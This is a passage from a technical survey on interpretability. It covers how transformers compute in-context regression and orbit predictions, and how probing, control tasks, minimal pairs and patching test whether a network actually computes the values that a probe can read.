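Researchers can identify the operations more directly in networks with linear attention. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained such networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix. Regression is the special case in which $A$ holds the example inputs, $B$ their targets, $C$ the new input and $D$ the missing answer. They removed unnecessary attention heads and rounded the weights, checking that accuracy did not suffer. In the unrestricted version of the task, each layer then came down to three numbers and a simple update. Its main parts are

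$$A \leftarrow A - \eta\rho\,AA^\top A, \qquad D \leftarrow D - \gamma\rho\,BA^\top C$$

where $\rho$ depends on the size of $A$, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The change to $D$ is like a gradient step. The change to $A$ shrinks the directions with high curvature more than the others, so the problem gets easier for the next layer. Lutz and colleagues ran this rule next to the original networks and compared the activations after every layer. The mean squared difference was never above 0.0006. They also proved that the rule, with suitable constants, converges at a second-order rate.

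This is much stronger evidence than similar predictions would be, because it specifies the operations and checks them against the activations. It also shows that the disagreement over gradient descent and Newton's method is partly about naming. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found the same update in the regression case and called it GD++, a form of preconditioned gradient descent, while Lutz and colleagues consider it closer to a Newton-type method.

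A network may not need to iterate at all. With one input variable and an intercept, the least-squares prediction at a new point $u$ has a simple formula:

$$\hat{y}(u) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar{x})$$

In this formula, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the targets. Attention can compute the averages and products, but the formula also requires a division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses layer normalisation to divide. This standard operation shifts and rescales a list of activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the list is $(V, c, -c, -V)$ and $c$ is very small, its standard deviation is about $V/\sqrt{2}$. Normalising the list turns $c$ into about $\sqrt{2}\,c/V$, which performs the required division. Two layers are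 then enough, the first to subtract the averages and the second to compute the slope.

Hagiwara trained ten two-layer networks to predict the least-squares answer and checked whether the second normalisation divided by $V$. All ten had low final error, but the scaling factor correlated above 0.9 with $1/V$ in only two. In the most accurate network the correlation was 0.51, so that network probably found the answer another way. The networks' small size also favoured the formula, because two gradient steps would take three layers in Hagiwara's own construction. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), hides the new point while the network computes the averages, so the construction no longer depends on many examples. Hagiwara reports a trained network that uses this construction.

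### Where trained transformers depart from the solvers

A solver's update rule applies to any regression problem, including those absent from a network's training data. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether this is also true of softmax transformers. They trained networks of up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps, in line with Fu and colleagues' result. But increasing the depth from 32 to 64 layers made little difference, and the mean squared error levelled off around 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the error that gradient descent eventually reaches.

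Liu and colleagues then tested a 12-layer network on regression targets ten times larger than those in training, and its mean squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. With either solver, multiplying the targets by ten also multiplies every estimate and every error by ten, so the squared error after a fixed number of steps grows by a factor of only 100. The network is therefore not a general implementation of either solver.

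The architecture is part of the problem. Liu and colleagues proved that a single layer of softmax attention can't exactly square its inputs, so it can't exactly multiply two arbitrary numbers, and both solvers depend on multiplication. The proof doesn't rule out a good approximation over the range of the training data. They had more success training networks built from multiplications and additions to perform individual gradient steps. Applying these networks repeatedly reduced the error to about 10⁻¹³.

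In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered a few examples in a prompt to push one model's prediction to a chosen wrong value, then gave the same prompt to another model. Two models that run the same algorithm should make the same mistake. Prompts designed against one-step gradient descent did not push softmax transformers to the chosen value. On prompts designed against the transformers, the transformers and least squares made very different predictions. Since Newton's iteration converges to least squares, the second result is also evidence that the deeper networks do not run an exact Newton solver.

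The altered prompts worked well across copies of 3- and 6-layer transformers trained from different random starts, but progressively worse across copies of larger transformers, although these copies had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't reveal the mechanism, and that the copies may run the same algorithm with different parameters.

These failures are consistent with the layer-by-layer match, because Fu and colleagues tested their network on the kind of data it was trained on. An approximate solver tuned to that data would explain both sets of results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, similarly concludes that the training distribution shapes the algorithm a transformer learns.

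### Models trained on ordinary text

The networks above all learned only regression or a closely related task. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed more broadly in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models trained on text also perform gradient descent implicitly when they learn from examples in a prompt. They pointed to a mathematical correspondence between attention and gradient updates, and found that prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them changed the models' behaviour in similar ways. This similarity is weak evidence of gradient descent, since any two methods that learn the same task from the same examples will tend to agree. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that real language models do not learn from prompts by gradient descent.

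More recent experiments confirm that language models can do numerical regression. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can predict new values of unfamiliar functions. Their errors are generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a standard statistical method that weights known points by their similarity to the new one. The errors are also well below those from copying the nearest example, so the models do more than look up a value in the prompt. This comparison doesn't show how the models compute their predictions.

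## Planetary orbits

Gradient descent and Newton's iteration are hard to tell apart inside a network because both produce estimates of the same weights. The two classic ways of predicting a planet's position differ much more in their intermediate values. One calculates the force on the planet at each moment, and the other the shape of its orbit. Both give the same positions, so a network that predicts positions well might be using either method or something else.

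In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that every planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. To use his description, one fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The force determines how the velocity changes, so the planet's current position and velocity are enough to predict its next position. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, two successive positions will do, because the difference between them gives the velocity:

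$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{G m_2}{\lVert x_t\rVert^3}\,x_t$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, and the last term is the effect of gravity.

As an example, take an orbit with a semi-major axis (half the longest diameter) of 1 and an eccentricity of 0.5. Eccentricity is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. In units where $Gm_2 = 1$, the two descriptions give these values:

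| Quantity | Closest to the sun | Farthest from the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Speed | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Force per unit of mass | 4 | 0.44 |
| Semi-major axis | 1 | 1 |
| Eccentricity | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Newtonian reference trace changes at every step, while the Keplerian one stays constant throughout the orbit. But the planet's current position and velocity determine both. For example, the distance $r$ and speed $v$ give the semi-major axis $a$ through $1/a = 2/r - v^2$, which equals 1 at both the nearest point (4 − 3) and the farthest (1.33 − 0.33). Newton derived each description from the other, and *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) gives geometric proofs in both directions. A network that holds the values for one description therefore has most of what it needs for the other.

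### Accurate positions, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on positions alone. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, for a total of 20 billion training tokens. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the earth to the sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next bin.

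On new solar systems, the predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Judging by the study's error figures, a rule that repeats the last position would have an R² of about 0.998. The network's mean squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further on a new task. They supplied the true force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system at 1% of the time steps, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

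For a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's law. Two of them were

$$F \propto \left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\frac{1}{1/r+m_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

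Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The one on the right is nearly constant, because no planet in the data has more than a thousandth of the sun's mass.

Symbolic regression itself can find the right law. As a control, Vafa and colleagues applied it to the predictions of a simple predictor that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and averages the known forces for the two most similar states. The regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

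They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because the samples were drawn at random from one test set and the predictions all came from one fine-tuned network. A single function can't follow five different laws on interchangeable samples. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fitted the predictions well.

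The control also had an advantage, since it received the masses. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't infer it from the positions. It had only two labelled time steps from each test system to work from. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in a further experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. Both bodies then circle a common centre, and their distances from it give the ratio of their masses. The resulting force law was still wrong, with force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

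### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers one quantity, but a network that has learned Newton's description should learn many related quantities easily. Vafa and colleagues used this idea to build a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some patterns over others when several fit the data. Researchers fine-tune the network on many small made-up tasks and examine how it generalises from each, rather than reading its activations as the probes described so far do.

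The researchers must first choose a *world model*, which here means a set of possible states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts at position 1 on a short line and moves left, moves right or stays. The inputs "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both put it at position 2. For each task, they give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs. If the network generalises by position, it should give the same label to any two inputs that lead to the same position.

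Write $\phi(x)$ for the state of input $x$, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the prediction after fine-tuning on task $D$. The *inductive bias towards respecting state* (R-IB) and *towards distinguishing state* (D-IB) are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

with the average taken over many tasks and pairs of inputs. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score is enough alone. A network that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, and random guessing does the reverse.

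Orbits have infinitely many states, so the probe compares how similar two states are with how similar the network's predictions for them are. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 tasks whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

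Their results for the board game Othello show that a network can score poorly even when pretraining taught it something useful. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white tiles on 64 squares, and the networks learned from lists of moves. The table compares a transformer pretrained on these lists with one that started each new task from random weights. The last column gives their accuracy at deciding which colour has more tiles, a task that depends on the whole board.

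| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

The pretrained network scores no better on R-IB and worse on D-IB, yet it learns the new task far better. Vafa and colleagues report a link between the probe and this kind of learning. They combine the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on three board tasks, but they give these values without signs. The published scores for the ten networks reproduce the values only as negative correlations, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse on the new tasks. This is partly because random guessing raises D-IB, which raises the combined score. R-IB and D-IB are more informative separately.

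### Wrong boards with the right moves

Experiments with Othello suggest that such networks may represent only enough of the state to determine which moves are legal. The pretrained networks almost always predicted legal moves, and the transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board after a list of moves. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

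This resembles the digit recogniser that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, because training on moves doesn't penalise a network for confusing boards that have the same legal moves. Such a network would do poorly on an error measure that counts wrong squares but well on one that compares legal moves.

To test this idea more widely, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. All five tended to treat boards as more alike if the same moves were legal, although they didn't completely ignore other differences.

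### Two positions or a hundred

If the Othello networks keep only what they need to predict moves, the orbit network may keep only what it needs to predict positions, which doesn't have to include forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) searched transformers trained on orbits for the quantities in Kepler's description of orbits and those in Newton's.

They began with a possible defect in the earlier network. It divided coordinates into bins and started each bin with its own random list of activations, so training had to learn which bins were close together in space. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe predicted the coordinates from these lists with an R² of 0.86. The typical error is $\sqrt{1-0.86}$, or 37%, of the coordinates' standard deviation. For bins spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU, that is about 11 AU, more than the distance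 from the sun to Saturn.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate the force, which depends on distance. But each bin still has its own list of activations, so no position is lost, and later layers could work out distances from a nonlinear map. The network's accurate predictions suggest that it recovered positions well enough for that purpose.

In tests on simple sine waves, halving the number of bins cut the share of variance that the map left unexplained, $1-R^2$, by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the training data cut it by about 2.2. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. In free runs of these networks, small errors built up quickly and sometimes sent the planet into the sun, so the researchers added noise to the positions during training to make the networks more robust.

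They trained these networks on simpler orbits, with one planet, a fixed sun and $Gm_2 = 1$ throughout, and varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use. For each context length, they fitted linear probes for the force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, and reported the result from the best layer for each quantity. The percentages in brackets are the typical probe errors as a share of the quantity's standard deviation, $\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

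| Measure | 2 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 (3%) | about 0.9 (32%) |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 (32%) | about 0.998 (4%) |
| Error in long free runs | higher | lower |

The short-context network's typical error is ten times smaller than the long-context network's when the reference is Newton's force, but seven times larger when the reference is Kepler's ellipse. The adding models at the start showed the same reversal when the order of addition changed, but here both references describe the motion completely and correctly. Anyone who tested only for forces would conclude that the long-context network had learned less physics, even though its long-run predictions are more accurate.

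The long-context network does better in free runs because it has more positions from which to estimate the velocity. If each observed position has an independent error of typical size $\delta$, two positions give a poor estimate, and continuing in a straight line for $n$ steps produces an error of $\sqrt{(n+1)^2+n^2}\,\delta$, which is about $15\delta$ after ten steps. Gravity changes the exact figure, but the error still grows. A fit to 100 positions averages out most of the observation errors.

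In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a Keplerian network has a perfectly valid world model, because many models can do equally well when there is only one task. He suggests training on more varied tasks. For example, fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion, but Newton's laws still apply.

### How far the simplified orbits can be trusted

The simplified data favoured a force-based method that uses two positions. When $Gm_2$ is the same for every orbit, the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's position, so a network doesn't need to infer the star's mass. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. A network can't infer this mass from two positions, because the mass affects only how the velocity changes, and measuring that change takes a third position. A network restricted to two positions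 therefore couldn't make accurate predictions on the original task.

A readable force may also come almost free with an accurate prediction. Rearranging the earlier formula shows that, for short time steps, the pull of gravity is proportional to

$$x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}$$

This is a weighted sum of three positions. If the activations hold the predicted position and the two before it, a linear probe can calculate the force even if the network never did, just as a probe can add a 3 and a 4. The approximation is worse near the sun, where the force changes quickly, so it may not account for an R² of 0.999. It could more easily account for the R² of 0.9 in the long-context network.

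The probes also find only the quantities that researchers think to look for, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. High scores for the ellipse don't exclude a third description that would fit the activations even better. The inductive bias probe has the same weakness, since its users have to specify a world model in advance.

### What fine-tuning measures

The force experiments by Vafa and colleagues have a different problem. Fine-tuning changes every layer of the network, so a bad result may come from those changes rather than from what the network computed before fine-tuning. To test this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the original network without changing it. They evaluated both methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

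| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning had made the network worse at representing some of the quantities it needed. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data. The star had the same mass in every example, so the network could reduce its error on those examples without learning a general rule.

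This explanation fits the test on our solar system but not the larger test, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses and still got no correct formula.

The probe result also has limits. Its average error of 25% is large for a quantity that follows from a simple law, and Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the same 50 test sets. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder that also depended on the distance and the star's mass. The force could be read much more easily from the network than from the raw input, but only approximately.

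Both results can be true, because a network can contain the relevant information without using it when it learns something new. Internò and colleagues measured how well the original activations predict the force, while Vafa and colleagues measured whether the network generalises from a few examples according to Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems. They also supplied the force at 10 of the 450 time steps in each system, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could easily state Newton's law of gravitation, so failing such a test shows only that a model didn't apply the law, not that it doesn't know it.

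### Does the network use what a probe reads?

The force and ellipse probes don't show that the networks use these quantities. Showing that would take an intervention. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) intervened on networks that predict the next state of a physical system. They found the direction in the activations that best predicted the system's energy, then replaced the value along that direction with its value from another input.

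In a system with Newtonian gravity, the probe read the energy with an R² of 0.80. But after the replacement, the change in the network's prediction was almost uncorrelated with the change in energy (−0.02). The replacement was not too weak to have any effect, because it did affect a separate readout that Liao and Cao had trained to output the energy (correlation 0.39).

This matters for the ellipse because an orbit's energy determines its semi-major axis $a$. With $Gm_2 = 1$, the energy per unit of mass is $-1/(2a)$. A network that receives the full current state does not need this number, so the ellipse values in the short-context network may well be a by-product. The result is less relevant to the long-context network, which could benefit from a fitted ellipse. Liao and Cao also point out that changing one direction can miss a quantity that a network stores in several places.

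A pendulum experiment gave a more positive result. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) searched a video-prediction model for a quantity that stays constant during each swing. In three trained models, the search found a quantity that correlated with the pendulum's energy at 0.967 to 0.975. But readouts from six untrained models correlated at up to 0.908, so the 0.91 for gravitational force should also be compared with the result from an untrained network.

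When the trained models ran freely, this quantity drifted, although it should have stayed constant. Bao pushed it back towards its starting value at each step, and the error in the predicted video fell by about 3% in all three models. Holding random quantities constant instead usually raised the error, typically by about half, but in one model 3 of the 20 random quantities gave a lower error than the energy-like one. The models' predictions evidently depend somewhat on this quantity, but its drift accounts for little of their error.

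### Different measures, different winners

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of a transformer about the same size as the original orbit network. They measured the positions in free runs, the force after fine-tuning and the drift in *angular momentum*. Per unit of mass, angular momentum is the planet's distance from the star times its sideways speed, and it stays constant along an orbit. In the example at the start of this section, it is 0.87 at both the near end (0.5 × 1.73) and the far end (1.5 × 0.58).

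The basic version predicts absolute positions. Another version predicts each planet's movement relative to its star. Christou and colleagues added a temporal penalty to some versions, which trains the network to make a planet's activations change predictably as the planet moves. The pairwise version has an extra component that uses the distances and relative motion between bodies. Each network received 32 time steps and then generated 128 more. The table gives averages over three training runs.

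| Version | Position error (AU²) | Angular-momentum drift |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Basic, also trained on angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative with temporal penalty | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The pairwise version predicts positions most accurately, but the relative version keeps angular momentum most nearly constant. Adding the temporal penalty to the relative version makes its positions more accurate but increases the drift in angular momentum. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially for the basic version, whose position error varied greatly. Training the basic version to also output the correct angular momentum reduced both its position error and its drift in every run, even though the network doesn't use that output when it generates positions.

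For the force test, Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each version on 25 labelled time steps per orbit. The relative version with the temporal penalty gave the best directions of the nine versions, with an average cosine of 0.544 between the predicted and true directions, against 0.337 for the basic version. This comparison uses only one pretraining run per version. The force always points from the planet to its star, so subtracting their positions gives the exact direction. Even the best version was still far off, since a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57°.

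## Unwritten values in language-model arithmetic

Suppose a prompt states that a = 1 + b and b = 2 + 3, and asks for a. A language model that writes out its reasoning produces the sub-answer 5, which anyone can check. If the model immediately answers 6, it may have computed the 5 internally, or it may have used another method, such as a memorised table, to get the answer from the three digits. A probe alone can't show which happened. In the orbit networks, a probe could read an energy that had almost no effect on the predictions. Values that are readable but barely used are more likely when prompts are full of numbers, because later activations contain traces of those numbers.

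The question matters more now that models do well without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested questions that chain several facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. In an appendix, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both correctly added uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments below use much smaller models because they need access to a model's activations.

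### Readable values that the output ignores

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task whose intermediate values follow from a formula. A transformer receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$. It must give the digit at that position in the base-$B$ form of $N$, counting from 0 on the right:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets round down, and mod $B$ gives the remainder after division by $B$. For $N = 500$, $B = 7$ and $D = 2$, the reference trace is $7^2 = 49$, $500/49 \approx 10.2$, $\lfloor 500/49 \rfloor = 10$, and $10 \bmod 7 = 3$.

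Three ten-layer networks trained on numbers below 1,000 and bases from 2 to 30 averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base missing from the training data. Linear probes seemed to confirm the formula. At the token for $D$, they predicted $B^D$ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with 0.96. At the output positions, they predicted the final digit with an R² of 0.94 in the last layer.

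Two controls gave mixed results. A linear regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached an R² of only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient, so these values are much easier to read from the activations than from the raw numbers. But they could also be read from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1.

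Darade and Thorat then intervened on the connection that should carry the quotient to the answer. In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, so researchers can block or replace what the output positions receive from the token for $D$ without changing anything else. Blocking this connection in layers 2 to 9 (the numbering starts at 0) left accuracy at 91%, but blocking layer 1 as well cut it to 35%. The output therefore depended mostly on what $D$'s token held after a single layer. The quotient was already quite readable at that stage, so the timing doesn't rule out that the output used it.

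Patching gave a clearer result. In every layer, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from $D$'s token with what those positions would read in a second prompt. If the second prompt has $N = 600$ instead of 500, its quotient is about 12.2 and its answer is 5, so a connection that carried the quotient should make the patched network answer 5 instead of 3. Second prompts that differed only in $N$ or only in $B$ never changed the answer, while those that differed only in $D$ switched it to the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases, so the connection carried $D$ and nothing else that affected the answer.

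A search for a small set of sufficient connections between tokens supported the same conclusion. The networks kept 93.4% accuracy with about 28% of the possible connections, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ took mostly separate routes until they met at the output positions. The search provides no statistical certificate for this circuit, and other circuits might work equally well.

Darade and Thorat show that the output doesn't get the quotient from $D$'s token, where the probes read it best. The output positions could still compute it once they have received all three numbers, and Darade and Thorat don't claim otherwise. They suggest that the quotient might be at $D$'s token because a transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a calculation that the output positions need can also run there, even though nothing uses the result.

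### When a probe beats the output

A probe sometimes finds the right value even though the model's answer is wrong. This does not necessarily mean that the model had the value and lost it just before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a short counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activations $R$ equal $Z$. The model turns the activations into one score for each answer, $S = (0,\ Z-2)$, and picks the answer with the higher score. The scores are (0, −2) when the correct answer is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on either the activations or the scores would be right every time, because the second score also differs between the two cases, so no information is lost between the activations and the scores.

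Entropy, written $H$, measures how much uncertainty about $Z$ remains, in bits. If $\hat{Z}$ is the model's answer, then

$$H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R)$$

In the example, the three values are 1, 0 and 0. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the full gap between the first and third values, whereas a loss before the scores would appear only as a gap between the second and third.

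A fair test is therefore to train one decoder on the activations and another on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, using prompts that assign tasks to six entities, add distracting text and then ask for one entity's task. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, and their log losses did not differ reliably. The decoders had only 20 training examples per possible answer, so they could have missed a modest loss of information.

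In another of their experiments, six models tracked a variable through short Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe still found the right one far more often than chance, but no probe did better than the model's own scores. The value the probe found was often the one the model scored second highest.

### Control tasks

A probe can also get values right by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. One of their tasks was to label each word's part of speech. In the matching *control task*, every word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same in all sentences. The activations can't encode these labels, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

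| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural-network probe can memorise random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. In ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

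*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels are an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

Newer controls target the specific shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a patch with activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches succeed more often early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control task therefore assigns one random label to all activations from the same position, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

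### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

Control tasks detect probes that compute too much of the answer themselves instead of reading it from the network. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for the opposite error, where a probe fails to find a value that the network holds. The test case was the simplest available, a digit copied from the question.

The method uses *minimal pairs*, which are prompts that differ in a single token. From 77 maths word problems, Shalev Merin made sets of ten versions that were identical except for the last digit of one number. Any difference between their activations at the last token of the prompt must come from that digit. As a simple picture, write these activations as $h_d = c + u_d$, where $c$ depends on the rest of the problem and $u_d$ is the trace left by the digit $d$. Subtracting the average of the ten versions removes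 $c$:

$$h_d - \bar{h} = u_d - \bar{u}$$

A probe trained on these differences read the digit in problems with entirely new wording. Its accuracy averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three language models and was 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth, compared with 0.10 for guessing. An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, scored 0.12 to 0.27. Training the ordinary probe on about 45,000 questions raised its best accuracy to 0.52, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

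The ordinary probe fails because $c$ varies much more between questions than $u_d$ does between digits. In one model, the spread among the ten versions of a question was 5–7% of the spread between questions, and it lay along directions in which questions vary a lot. In bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where $c$ hardly varies, an ordinary probe read the digits almost perfectly. The comparison between the ordinary and minimal-pair probes is slightly uneven, because the minimal-pair probe uses all ten versions of each test question. It can show that a digit is present but can't read the digit from a single new prompt.

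A probe may fail even when the value is there, and a probe that succeeds may be reading the inputs. The last token held traces of everything that Shalev Merin varied, including the number and colour of the benches in an irrelevant sentence about a park. A probe trained to find a computed value could instead calculate it from these traces. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a related problem in a task about the changing contents of boxes, where probes read the contents stated at the start with 54–87% accuracy and the current contents with 0–29%.

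### Five questions about a computed value

Shalev Merin's protocol consists of five questions about a candidate value, such as the last digit of a + b. The tests use sets of problems in which the input digits vary together and everything else stays fixed.

The protocol first tests whether the value is more than copies of the inputs. A second probe receives only the input digits, each as a one-hot code, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the digit. Any function of one digit is a weighted sum of the entries in its code, so if the activations held only separate traces of a and b, a linear probe on them could do no better than this second probe. Shalev Merin calls the second probe's accuracy the *copy ceiling*. This baseline is stricter than Darade and Thorat's regression, which had one weight per number. In bare additions, just before the model answered, a probe read the last digit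 of the sum with 0.71 accuracy, against a copy ceiling of 0.10.

Beating the ceiling shows that the network combined the inputs, but not that it added them. In a second set of bare additions, the difference a − b beat its ceiling by 0.46 and the sum a + b by only 0.37, although the question never calls for the difference. The next question is therefore whether the readable value follows the operation. Shalev Merin wrote twin problems in which a friend either gives someone stickers or takes them away. After removing the copies, the test measures how much of the remaining variance in the activations each candidate explains. Write $V_+$ for these shares in the plus problems and $V_-$ for those in the minus problems. Then

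$$D_+ = V_+(a+b) - V_+(a-b), \qquad D_- = V_-(a-b) - V_-(a+b), \qquad I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_+ + D_-)$$

If the activations simply favour differences, $D_+$ falls by as much as $D_-$ rises, and $I$ stays the same. To pass, $D_+$ and $D_-$ must both be positive, and $I$ must be large enough compared with the average share of the value that the problem needs, $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_+(a+b) + V_-(a-b)\big)$.

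The third question is whether generic mixing of the inputs could produce the same pattern, and the answer determines how large the ratio must be. Shalev Merin generated 420 sets of artificial activations that contained copies of the inputs and a random nonlinear mixture of them, but no special code for a + b or a − b. The highest ratio among these sets was 0.19, and the protocol requires at least 0.30 from a real network.

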